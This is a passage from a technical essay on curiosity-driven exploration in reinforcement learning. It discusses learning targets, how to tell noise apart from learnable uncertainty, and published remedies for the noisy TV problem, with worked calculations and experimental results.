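The two middle rows are "satisficing" targets, which accept any action that is good enough. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines them by a tolerance, like the 0.02 and 0.1 here. At the far end, a random action requires no learning but usually performs badly, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) points out.

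Lu and colleagues prove a limit on regret that includes both costs. If the information ratio, explained below, is the same at every step, the limit over T steps is

regret ≤ √(bits in the target × T × information ratio) + regret of the target policy

The first term covers the reward lost while learning the target, and the second covers the reward lost by settling for it. The information ratio is the square of the reward the agent expects to lose in a step, divided by the number of bits it gains about the target in that step. A low ratio means the agent gives up little reward for the information it gains.

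If the ratio is 1 for both targets, the limit for 100 plays is 28 when the agent looks for the best machine and 23 when it accepts any machine within 0.1 of the best. Over 10,000 plays, the limits are 282 and 661. The easier target is better only when the agent has few plays, because the small loss per play from settling for a slightly worse machine adds up.

The ratio also shows how a target excludes trivia. If the agent stops playing to read a file of random bits, it gives up reward and learns nothing about the machines, so the ratio for that step is infinite. The theory still allows useful detours because Lu and colleagues can count information over several steps. An action that reveals nothing immediately, such as setting up a telescope, then gets credit for the information it leads to later.

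A designer may not know enough about a problem to pick a suitable tolerance. Arumugam and Van Roy therefore let the agent compute its own target at each step by minimising

bits needed to learn the target + β × average squared loss per play

The designer sets only β, which determines how many bits the agent should be willing to learn to avoid a given loss. If the agent is limited to the four targets in the table, it should play at random when β is 1, accept any machine within 0.1 of the best when β is 100, accept any within 0.02 when β is 10,000, and look for the best machine when β is 100,000. The actual algorithm isn't restricted to these four targets and recalculates its target as the agent's beliefs change.

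Arumugam and Van Roy ran the algorithm on sets of 50 and 250 machines. They compared it with Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each action with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. For some values of β, the new agent found the best machine sooner. These results show that simple targets can speed up learning, but they barely test whether a target protects an agent from distraction. The only irrelevant information in these problems was the exact quality of the poorer machines.

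### A robot that selects what to learn

In a recent study of robot exploration, the agent chooses which features of the world to learn about. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, studied robots with up to 119 unknown physical parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients. Their method first selects the parameters that the robot's movements can reveal. It then subtracts any apparent information about these that the remaining parameters could explain. With one parameter of each kind, the calculation is

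adjusted information = a − c² / b

where a and b measure how strongly the robot's observations depend on the selected parameter and on the other one, and c measures how much the two effects overlap. When a robot pushes a box, for example, extra mass and extra friction both slow the box down. If a and b are 4 and c is 3.5, only 0.94 of the 4 units of information about mass remain, because friction could account for the rest.

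In simulations of four robots, the method predicted motion 35% better than an agent that sought information about every parameter, and 22% better than a version that selected parameters but made no correction for the others. The methods' parameter estimates were about equally accurate overall, but some parameters affect motion much more than others. For one humanoid robot, the method selected 16 of the 119 parameters, and these accounted for 53% of the error in predicted motion.

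Yu and colleagues also gave a real robot arm three cubes of unknown mass and friction. The arm had to explore them, pick the one with the most friction and balance the stack. The full method succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 17% without the correction and 8% for the agent that sought information about everything. Each method had only six trials on each of three versions of the task, but the gap is large. In a separate test, a wheeled robot had to cope with a broken axle or a heavy trailer. The agent that sought information about everything spent 89.5% of its exploration time on mass and friction, while the full method spent 52.5%, leaving more time to identify the actual fault.

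The results show that seeking information about everything can be a poor strategy even when every parameter describes the robot or something it touches. But the method selects parameters for being easy to identify rather than important. If the designers had also listed the positions of a thousand pebbles in clear view of the robot's camera, the selection rule would not have excluded them. The designers avoided this by choosing a sensible list of parameters beforehand, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on having one.

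Their theorem doesn't explain the results either. It guarantees that the method collects at least a certain fraction of the information an agent pursuing all the parameters would collect. That agent did worst in the balancing task, so collecting nearly as much information as it does is not obviously an advantage.

### When nobody knows what will matter

The main objection to all these methods is that designers turned to curiosity because they didn't know what the agent would need to learn. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that has never scored can't work out the value of picking up a key, because it doesn't know that keys open doors.

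The value of information has this problem too. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Value of Information: Four Examples*, a graduate student in operations research notes that decision analysis usually assumes a complete model. For a problem like choosing a career, finding out what the options are may be harder than choosing between them. It is also difficult to predict what the first round of research will reveal.

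More capability would help with this. An ideal agent that considered every computable world would give some weight to worlds where the key opens a door, so it could calculate the key's value. The objection therefore applies mainly to limited agents, which are the kind designers have.

A designer can reply that a target can be broad. Suppose the agent now knows that one of about a million possible rules generated the earlier table of 10,000 yes-or-no entries. A second table of the same size is random. The designer doesn't know which entries will matter, so they ask the agent to prepare for a question about any entry in either table.

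| Forty readings from | Information gain | Average fall in uncertainty about the question |
|---|---|---|
| The table with a rule | 20 bits | 0.5 bits |
| The random table | 40 bits | 0.002 bits |

Information gain favours the random table by two to one, while the broad target favours the table generated by a rule by 250 to one, because an agent that knows the rule can answer every question about that table. Unlike information gain, a target based on predictions can therefore give an agent a direct reason to look for laws, even when the designer doesn't know which law will be useful.

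This works only if the agent plans ahead. The first entry it reads from the table with a rule reveals almost nothing about any other entry, since the million candidates differ on every entry. An agent that used EPIG to rate one reading at a time would see no difference between the tables. To see one, it would have to consider a series of readings together, which takes much more computation.

Bickford Smith and colleagues have some evidence that broad targets work in practice. In the test with the 1s and 7s, they also ran EPIG without specifying which digits mattered. It drew its target cases from the whole pool, so most were other digits, yet it still performed strongly. But someone had already restricted the pool to handwritten digits, so even this broad target excluded almost everything else.

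The range of questions has to be limited. If the target includes every possible question, it includes how many hairs are on each person's head and what each entry in the random table is. The agent would still learn the laws first, because each one answers many questions. After that, only trivia would be left, and each trivial fact would still answer one question in the target.

### Whether the difficulty moves to the designer

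Specifying a target leaves part of the problem to whoever specifies it. Arumugam and Van Roy's agent computes its own target, but the designer still supplies the reward function and β. When the agent decides how precisely to find a good slot machine, it is working from the designer's decision that payouts are what matter. Looks's proposal to weight data by importance also leaves someone to decide what is important. A language model could judge which questions are interesting, but its standards would come largely from the people who wrote and selected its training data.

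However, the designer only has to specify the final goal, which is a much smaller task than listing everything worth knowing. A designer who wants an agent to cure a disease doesn't have to say that proteins, microscopes or statistics are relevant. The agent can work this out by estimating how much learning about each would improve its chances of finding a cure. This is a problem of inference and planning, so a more capable agent will solve it better.

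Mistakes in the final target are harder to fix this way. If the doctor's payoffs depend only on whether the patient recovers from the current illness, a sign of a second disease has no value, however serious that disease is. An agent that seeks information for its own sake might investigate the sign. Adding outcomes to the payoffs reduces the risk of ignoring such signs, but gives the agent more chances to collect information nobody needs.

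A powerful agent could also change what a badly designed target refers to. Suppose the designer defines the target as whatever the agent is likely to encounter, to avoid having to list questions. If the agent then fills its surroundings with mazes, most of what it encounters will be mazes, and learning their layouts will count as preparation for the future. The designer can prevent this by fixing the set of questions in advance, but the set will then omit any important question nobody thought of at the time.

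## Whether the line between noise and ignorance lies in the world or in the model

An agent that ignores noise and studies everything else has to tell the two apart. If the line between them is a fact about the world, a more capable agent should be better at finding it. If the line depends on the hypotheses a designer gave the agent, the designer has already decided part of what the agent will study, and better reasoning from those hypotheses won't change that.

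### A screen of unknown bits

Suppose a screen shows n bits each time the agent looks at it. The agent thinks there is an even chance that the bits are fresh coin flips on every look. Otherwise, the screen always shows the same string, and the agent considers all 2^n strings equally likely.

Before the first look, every string has the same probability, so the entropy of the result is n bits. If the bits are fresh, all of that entropy is irreducible. If they are fixed, none of it is. The expected information gain is the total minus the average irreducible part:

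n − (½ × n + ½ × 0) = n/2 bits

The agent gains this amount whichever account is true. Suppose it sees the string x. Fresh flips and a fixed string were equally likely to produce x, so the agent still gives each a probability of ½. But x is now the only fixed string still possible, so the probability that the source is fixed at x has risen from ½ × 2^(−n) to ½, which is n doublings. The formula for information gain weights these doublings by the new probability of ½, giving n/2 bits.

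If x appears again on the second look, the bits are almost certainly fixed, because fresh flips would repeat x only once in 2^n times. If a different string appears, the bits are fresh. Either result yields about 1 bit of information. The table shows the rewards for n = 1,000.

| Look | Information gain, either case | Surprisal if the bits are fixed | Surprisal if the bits are fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
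| First | 500 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Second | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1,001 bits |
| Each later look | practically 0 | practically 0 | 1,000 bits |

A prediction-error agent keeps watching fresh bits forever, while an information-seeking agent is finished with the screen after two looks. But if the information-seeking agent is equally unsure about another screen next door, it can gain another 500 bits there.

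If the agent's prior probability that the bits are fixed is p instead of ½, the first look yields p × n bits. It yields 1,000 bits at p = 1, where the screen is an unread file, and none at p = 0, where the screen is static. Two agents with different values of p make the same prediction about the first look and see the same string, but receive different rewards.

The reward can also differ a lot from what the agent ends up learning. After two looks, the agent has collected 501 bits of reward whether the bits it sees are fresh or fixed. If they are fresh, its final beliefs are only 1 bit away from where they started, since it has learned only that the fixed strings were wrong. The first 500 bits of reward were for a shift towards a false hypothesis. If they are fixed, its beliefs have moved 1,001 bits. The reward is therefore right on average but off by 500 bits in either case.

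### Three accounts of the same tosses

The agent could settle the question about the screen because it could look twice. If each bit appears only once, the agent may never be able to settle it from the data.

Three hypothetical agents watch a long series of coin tosses. One believes that every toss uses the same fair coin. Another believes that every toss uses a new coin, equally likely to have any bias from 0 to 1. The third believes that the results come from a tape printed in advance, and considers all possible tapes equally likely.

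| What the agent believes | Chance of heads on each toss | Information gain per toss | Total after 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fair coin | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| A new coin of unknown bias each time | ½ | 0.28 bits, about that coin | 279 bits |
| A tape printed in advance | ½ | 1 bit, about the tape | 1,000 bits |

All three give every possible series of 1,000 tosses the same probability, so no series is evidence for one account over another, and even perfect inference would leave the three agents' beliefs unchanged. The agent that believes in the tape gets 1 bit of reward per toss for as long as the tosses continue, as much as a prediction-error agent would. A preference for short descriptions barely helps it to change its mind, because memorising random bits takes about as much space as listing them.

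*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a widely used introduction, discusses the extreme version of the tape. In "version space learning", every hypothesis makes definite predictions and the learner discards any that makes a mistake. This learner cannot represent chance, so all its uncertainty counts as ignorance. The swapped coins resemble another of the paper's examples, a coin whose bias may change at any moment.

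The three accounts differ in what would happen if the agent could rewind the tape, toss the same coin twice or inspect the mechanism. So there may be a fact about which account is true, but the tosses alone don't reveal it.

### Parameters and hidden states

The swapped coins also show why it matters whether information is about a parameter or a hidden state. In a model with one coin, the bias is a parameter, a fixed quantity that every toss helps to estimate. In a model with swapped coins, the bias is a hidden state that changes, and knowing its old value doesn't help predict the next toss.

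Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, explain the difference with a cup of tea. Whether there is milk in the tea is a question about a hidden state, and what milky tea tastes like is a question about a parameter. They work in a framework called active inference, which scores a plan by adding three terms:

value of a plan = expected preferred outcomes + information about hidden states + information about parameters

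The two kinds of information can favor opposite actions. To learn about hidden states, an agent should look for observations with a clear meaning, such as the inside of the fridge. To learn about parameters, it should try things whose results it can't yet predict. In simulations by Schwartenbeck and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe option with a low reward and a risky one with a high reward. If the agent is certain that the risky option pays out half the time, it learns nothing from trying it and may avoid it, depending on its taste for risk. If the agent is only guessing that the chance is one half, the same option is attractive because a few tries will improve the guess.

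Whether something counts as noise or ignorance can depend on where the model puts it. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) built an agent that seeks information only about parameters and is penalized for irreducible randomness. One of its test worlds is a 10 × 10 grid with six butterflies. At each step, every butterfly moves in one of four directions or stays put, with equal probability. They call this a "parameter-free random walk". The movement has no unknown parameters, so watching a butterfly yields no information about parameters.

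The next table shows what would happen to the reward from one butterfly under other design choices. The table applies to a butterfly that stays away from the walls. In the second row, the agent begins by treating all possible odds for the five moves as equally likely.

| What the agent can learn about | First step | Thousandth step | Total over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only, odds already known | 0 | 0 | 0 |
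| Parameters only, odds unknown | 0.47 bits | 0.003 bits | about 15 bits |
| The butterfly's position, odds known | 2.3 bits | 2.3 bits | about 2,300 bits |

The last row is another example of the noisy TV problem. An agent that can see the whole grid learns each new position completely, so its information gain equals the full entropy of the butterfly's move, which is also what a prediction-error agent would expect to receive. Furutanpey and Dustdar point out that information about states equals this entropy when the agent can see everything, and they leave that information out of the reward. An information-seeking agent is therefore immune to noise only if its designer excludes information about passing states. The same exclusion would stop an agent from trying to learn which disease the next patient has.

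Furutanpey and Dustdar's agent estimates how much it has left to learn by counting how often it has taken each action in each situation. They defined a situation by the agent's own position and the number of butterflies left, ignoring where the butterflies were. Each catch therefore put the agent in situations it had rarely met, and it learned to chase butterflies. It caught 3.5 per episode on average, compared with 2.3 for an agent moving at random.

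If the definition had left out the number of butterflies, the counts would have given the agent no reason to catch any. If it had included their positions, there would have been up to a trillion arrangements, and almost every step would have looked new. The designers told the agent which parts of its world were noise, so it didn't discover this itself. The results also don't show that the agent avoids noise, as Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge. Caught butterflies don't come back, so the randomness soon runs out.

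### What the agent is able to observe

Even the uncertainty in a coin toss may be reducible. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Likewise, *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on correcting estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, notes that measuring more features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

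In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, two groups of points overlap when a program is given one feature of each point and separate cleanly when it is given two. The second feature removes noise but increases ignorance, because the program has a more complicated pattern to learn and needs more data. They conclude that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute, and cite the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who wrote in 2009 that the distinction is unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

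The available data matter even when the model stays the same. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that two standard ideas about ignorance contradict each other. One is that mutual information measures ignorance, and the other is that ignorance shrinks as more data arrive.

Suppose an agent gets all its data from one room, where it sees fair coin flips. A lamp in another room is either always on or always off, with equal odds. The agent's uncertainty about the lamp is 1 bit of mutual information, and none of it is noise, because one look into the other room would remove it. But the coin flips are independent of the lamp, so seeing a million more of them would not reduce that uncertainty.

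Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: chance, ignorance that more data from the same source would remove, and ignorance that only data from a different source would remove. The boundaries also depend on how much data the agent can collect. If one observation in 1,000 comes from the room with the lamp, an agent that makes only a few dozen observations will probably learn nothing about it.

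An observation can create something to learn. Young imagines two unrelated random bits and a sensor that reports only whether they match. Learning one bit doesn't help predict the other until the sensor reports, after which it is enough to work out the other with certainty. The report therefore raises the mutual information between the bits from 0 to 1 bit.

The line between noise and ignorance therefore moves as an exploring agent becomes more capable. An agent that can open the door to the second room can learn about the lamp. An agent with a fast enough camera can predict coin tosses, so each toss has a hidden state for it to discover. Greater power over the environment turns some noise into useful knowledge and some into trivia. Once the agent has the camera, it can learn how the next coin will land, and whether it spends its time doing so depends on whether its reward covers hidden states.

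### What the measures of ignorance measure

Researchers also disagree about whether mutual information is the right measure of ignorance within a single model. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) compares two beliefs about a coin. In one, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which is the usual way to represent knowing nothing. In the other, the coin has either two heads or two tails. Mutual information is 0.28 bits in the first case and 1 bit, the maximum, in the second, even though someone who has narrowed the coin down to two possibilities knows more.

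The measure depends on where a belief lies as well as how wide it is. An agent that is sure the bias is between 0.3 and 0.7 has 0.04 bits of ignorance, and one that is sure it is between 0.45 and 0.85 has 0.08, although the two ranges are equally wide. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures how much the remaining hypotheses conflict, which isn't the same as how little the learner knows.

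They are right about the word "ignorance", but their objection is weaker against using information gain to choose the next observation. One toss of the coin with two identical faces settles everything about it, while one toss of the unknown coin settles very little. Over ten tosses, however, the unknown coin offers more than 1 bit, and it keeps yielding a little afterwards, whereas the other coin yields nothing after the first toss. An agent that looks one toss ahead would therefore choose the coin with identical faces, and an agent that looks ten tosses ahead would choose the unknown coin.

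*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes a related criticism of BALD, which scores examples by their expected information about a model's parameters. It argues that BALD is only an estimate of how far the model's uncertainty will fall in the long run, and possibly a very poor one. The agent with the unknown coin expects its uncertainty about the next toss to fall by 0.28 bits after watching enough tosses, but the actual fall will be zero if the coin is fair and a full bit if it has two heads. The paper still finds BALD useful for choosing data, because it approximates the short-run fall in uncertainty about the parameters.

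To fix this, the paper starts with a decision. It defines uncertainty as the loss an agent expects even when it takes the best available action, and the reducible part as the amount of that loss the agent expects new data to remove. The right measure therefore depends on the decision. It is variance for someone penalised by the squared error of a guess, and entropy for someone scored on the logarithm of a stated probability. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) builds on this approach by including the comparison with outside evidence in the definition of risk.

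If this is right, an agent can't separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty until someone specifies what it is trying to decide. The line between noise and ignorance would then depend on a learning target, so it could not be used as a substitute for one.

The disagreement extends beyond mutual information. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought about the two uncertainties. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between hypotheses would call it maximal for the coin with two identical faces. Those who define it by how many hypotheses remain possible would call it nearly zero. Those who define it as distance from familiar data would say it depends on what else the learner has seen.

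The schools also disagree about aleatoric uncertainty. If a program can only fit straight lines but the data follow a curve, some error remains however much data it gets. One school calls this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while another disagrees because a better choice of model would. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that a practitioner who treats such errors as noise may miss a chance to improve the model.

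A curious agent could make the same mistake. If its hypotheses are all straight lines with random scatter around them, it will settle on the best line, treat the curve as scatter and stop looking. This is the reverse of the noisy TV problem, because the agent loses interest while there is still something to learn.

### Estimates that rise and fall together

Real systems have to estimate both uncertainties, and the estimates are often hard to tell apart. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the standard formula to split the total uncertainty about each photograph into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means that both rank the photographs the same way. An agent that used these estimates to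 avoid noise would also avoid most of what it could learn from.

Some correlation is unavoidable, since ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet and the programs have trained on fewer of them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. When they paired a detector of unfamiliar images with the uncertainty of an ordinary network, the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.15. This suggests that separate tools can distinguish noise from ignorance where the formula doesn't. But the detector had been trained on the same kind of image corruption that the test used, and it no longer outperformed the other methods when the corruption became more severe.

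In three of their four tests, Wimmer and colleagues found that the estimate of noise in a set of images fell as the training set grew. The actual noise doesn't depend on how many images a program has seen, so some of the estimated noise was evidently ignorance.

Better training can also make an estimate of ignorance worse. A common method is to train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions disagree. Young did this with groups of eight small networks on a noisy version of the lamp problem, in which the correct estimate was 0.53 bits throughout. The networks' disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, because they had all learned the best available prediction, that the lamp was equally likely to be on or off. An agent rewarded for disagreement would have stopped investigating the lamp without finding out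 whether it was on.

Young's result shows that a real agent's loss of interest in a source is weak evidence that the source is noise. The result applies to cases where the training data isn't enough to answer the question, so it doesn't show that disagreement always fails.

### Why a relative line can still guide action

Defenders of the distinction between noise and ignorance can accept that it depends on the model and still find it useful. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that once the inputs, outputs and hypotheses are fixed, a sound learner with enough data will find the best hypothesis and cannot reduce whatever uncertainty remains. If the hypotheses are flexible enough, as with large neural networks, the best one should also be close to the truth.

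The screen of unknown bits supports this view. An agent that starts with a one-in-a-million chance that the bits are fixed gets far less reward from its first look than one that starts with an even chance. But if a 1,000-bit string appears twice, the odds that it is fixed grow by a factor of 2^1000, and both agents become practically certain. Their priors affect their initial reward but hardly affect where they finally draw the line. Only an agent that had ruled out fixed strings would never change its mind. An ideal agent that considers every computable world, including random ones, rules out neither fixed nor random bits.

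Young's contradiction also becomes less serious for an agent that explores. It disappears if "reducible" means reducible by any possible data, which Young expects most practitioners to say they meant. Young replies that many systems in practice only collect more of the same data. But an exploring agent can look elsewhere, so the actions available to it determine which uncertainty it can reduce. That is a fact about the agent and its surroundings, however anyone describes them.

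Some randomness also seems to belong to the world itself. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), the line between noise and ignorance usually depends on the model, but the randomness of radioactive decay is irreducible under physical law, and no wider set of hypotheses would make it predictable.

These are good reasons to think that a capable agent with a broad range of hypotheses can identify noise reliably, at least where it can repeat an observation. They don't show that it will avoid trivia, because even the record of a random process, such as last year's log of radioactive decays, is a fixed string that the agent can learn.

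A designer could use the line between noise and ignorance to keep an agent away from trivia by leaving all fixed strings out of its hypotheses, so that it treats every unread screen as static. The agent would never waste time on random digits, but it would also ignore a screen showing a warning or a proof unless the designer had included hypotheses about warnings and proofs. To choose which hypotheses to include, the designer would have to decide what is worth learning.

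## Whether better agents ignore noise in experiments

The proofs that an ideal agent ignores noise assume that it computes its beliefs exactly. Trained agents instead estimate their uncertainty with neural networks that are still learning. Many of them take images as input, so they can't list every hypothesis as the agents in the AIXIjs gridworlds could. A trained agent with a sound reward might therefore still chase static because its estimates are wrong.

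In the 2018 television experiment, Burda and colleagues rewarded agents for prediction errors and found that giving them an action that switched channels slowed them drastically. They concluded that an agent that causes the randomness itself can gain reward without making progress. Many later tests therefore give the agent an action that produces noise.

### Repairs from before 2025

In 2019 Deepak Pathak and colleagues proposed training several models from different random starting points and rewarding an agent more when their predictions disagree, as measured by variance. The table shows this for a single pixel, which is either black (0) or white (1). In the new room the pixel is always white, and on the television it is random.

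| Situation | Predictions of three models | Disagreement reward | Squared error of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New room, before training | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| New room, after training | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Television, before training | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Television, after training | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

After enough training on static, all the models learn to predict grey. Their predictions are still wrong for every frame, but they match each other, so the reward for disagreement disappears.

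Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, tested ensemble disagreement as a reward. In MiniGrid, a set of simple gridworlds, they gave the agent an action that replaced about half of its next observation with random numbers, and the reward worked well. In the video games Super Mario and Space Invaders, an extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs, and the reward no longer protected the agent reliably. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the method fails when the source of noise contains many new states. Each photograph is also a new input to the models, so their predictions probably continue to disagree.

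Random network distillation (RND) failed the same tests, though many researchers had thought it immune to noise. An RND agent tries to predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network given its current observation, and its reward is the prediction error. The network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the agent can learn to predict the output for any observation it sees repeatedly. But a noisy television keeps producing observations the agent has never seen. In MiniGrid, RND explored well without the television and poorly with it.

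In Plan2Explore, a 2020 method, the agent learns a model of its world, imagines short sequences of about 15 steps, and receives a reward for the disagreement among its models at each step (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, *CIG*, 2026). It can therefore head for a place where its models disagree before it has been there.

#### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed a cheaper repair that needs only one network. The network has two outputs, a prediction of the next observation and a prediction of how far off that will be. The agent's reward is

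reward = squared error − η × predicted variance

where η sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. The network learns by minimising

squared error / predicted variance + λ × log(predicted variance)

The first term encourages the network to admit uncertainty where it makes large errors, and the second stops it from claiming to be uncertain about everything. For an outcome with an average squared error of e, the best variance to predict is e/λ. Once the network has learned this, static yields an average reward of

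e × (1 − η/λ)

If η and λ are equal, the reward is zero. If λ is larger than η, the network underestimates the noise and the television still attracts the agent. The next table compares this calculation with the results Mavor-Parker and colleagues got when they varied the settings. The last two columns give the furthest distance reached in Mario and the number of new states visited in MiniGrid.

| World | η | λ | Calculated reward from static | Explored without the television | Explored with it |
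|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 2 | 1 | −1 × e | 616 | 715 |
| Mario | 2 | 10 | 0.8 × e | 1,092 | 451 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 0.1 | −9 × e, raised to 0 | 100 | 92 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 85 | 5 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 10 | 0.9 × e | 44 | 3 |

The calculation fits four of the rows. The exception is the fourth row, where static should have earned nothing on average, yet the agent visited only 5 new states. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that MiniGrid's mostly empty observations made the network tend not to predict uncertainty. Their MiniGrid agent also replaced negative rewards with zero. This probably made the problem worse, because if some frames of static earn slightly more than zero and others slightly less, replacing the negative rewards with zero leaves a positive average.

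With well-chosen settings, the agent was almost unaffected by the television in MiniGrid and explored further than all the other agents in the two noisy video games. Without the television, RND and a prediction-error agent that looked only at things it could affect did better in those games. The method also depends on variance estimates that can be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where an explorer most needs them.

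Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a natural noisy TV in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the banks move to random places whenever the player's car enters or leaves a maze. A prediction-error agent kept driving in and out, dropping dynamite whose explosions it couldn't predict. An agent that subtracted the noise learned that the police leave it alone if it robs no banks, which let it explore undisturbed. It explored extremely well in two of its five runs and well in two others, but gave up exploring in the fifth.

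#### Separating noise in hindsight

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett et al., 2023) uses two networks. After each step, the first takes the outcome and extracts a code for whatever the agent couldn't have predicted. The second reconstructs the outcome from this code, the previous observation and the action. The agent's reward is the reconstruction error.

For static, the code can contain the whole picture, so the agent earns no reward for watching it. But the code might also contain things the agent could have learned to predict, which would remove the reward for learning them. Jarrett and colleagues therefore train the code to be independent of the agent's situation and action. Their agent explored Montezuma's Revenge better than any earlier agent when the controller sometimes repeated the previous action, and as well as its predecessor when the controller worked normally.

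### Learning progress monitoring

In September 2025, Hou and colleagues returned to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement. Their method, learning progress monitoring, uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. An error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update.

The agent goes through the following steps:

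1. It acts, observes the result and measures the error of its current dynamics model.
2. It stores the error in a short queue of recent errors.
3. It asks the error model what error the previous version of the dynamics model would have made in this situation.
4. It receives a reward for the difference.
5. At regular intervals it updates both networks, so the current dynamics model becomes the previous one.

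In symbols,

reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

Suppose an update reduces the squared error on a corridor from 0.08 to 0.02. The reward for walking down the corridor is then ln(0.08/0.02), or about 1.4. If the error on a screen of static stays at 0.08 after the update, the average reward for watching it is zero.

A simpler method would keep a copy of the old dynamics model and test both versions on the same observation. Hou and colleagues argue that this comparison is too erratic, and they prove that it can be negative even when the agent has gained information. Averaging the old model's errors avoids this. They also prove that, under simplified assumptions about noise, their reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero only when the information gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information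 gain, which somewhat overstates the result. The theorem guarantees that a small reward means a small information gain, but the reward could still be large when the information gain is small.

#### Tests and results

The first test used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. With one method, the rewards for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 training steps. With the noise-subtracting method, this took about 400 steps, and the random pairs earned higher rewards for part of that time. With a third method, which rewards observations unlike those already seen, the random pairs never stopped earning higher rewards.

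The next test used a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit. One version had no noise. In another, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels, and in the third, a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever it stood idle. Averaged over ten runs, the learning-progress agent reached 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method. Its average across all three versions was 1,348, or 7.6% more than the runner-up's. It must therefore have reached about 1,269 places in the maze without noise, slightly fewer than the best rival's 1,276. Noise shouldn't help an agent explore, so its higher score with the noisy wall suggests that differences of this size are partly luck.

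In the third test, a car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent reached. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned random readings.

| Reward | Cells reached without noise | Cells reached with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
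| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance in time from earlier states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Distance between states, scaled by disagreement | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error on features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The learning-progress agent lost the least when noise was present, but four of the six other agents explored more than it did when there was no noise. Its 6-percentage-point lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because its own results had a standard deviation of 14.6 over five runs.

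Learning progress monitoring scored highest in four of six comparisons across three Atari games, each played with and without an action that showed random photographs. Adding this noise changed its scores by less than 5% in every game. In Space Invaders, the method that had done best without noise lost its entire score when noise was added. Learning progress monitoring also began to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with about 50 million for RND.

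Learning progress monitoring makes an agent more robust to noise, but a less cautious reward can lead to faster exploration in environments with little noise. The reward also doesn't depend on which learnable thing the agent learns about. Because it compares the logarithms of the old and new errors, it depends only on their ratio. Halving the error on a wallpaper pattern therefore gives the agent the same reward as halving the error on how a door works.

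### Results from 2026

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested several rewards on a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in the left half showed the same picture of 200 black or white pixels on every visit, while each cell in the right half showed new random pixels. The agent started in the right half, next to the border. Every agent trained the same kind of world model for 35,000 steps, and Bhaskara and Wang then measured the model's average error on the left half. Guessing grey for every pixel gives an error of about 7.07.

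| Reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, looking at the pictures | 6.84 |
| Fewest previous visits | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| RND, looking at the position | 2.22 |
| Error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

The prediction-error agent moved into the random half within a few thousand steps and learned almost nothing about the other half. RND failed in the same way when given the pictures, but not when given the agent's position, which contained no noise. Designers therefore remove some of the noise themselves when they choose what the agent observes.

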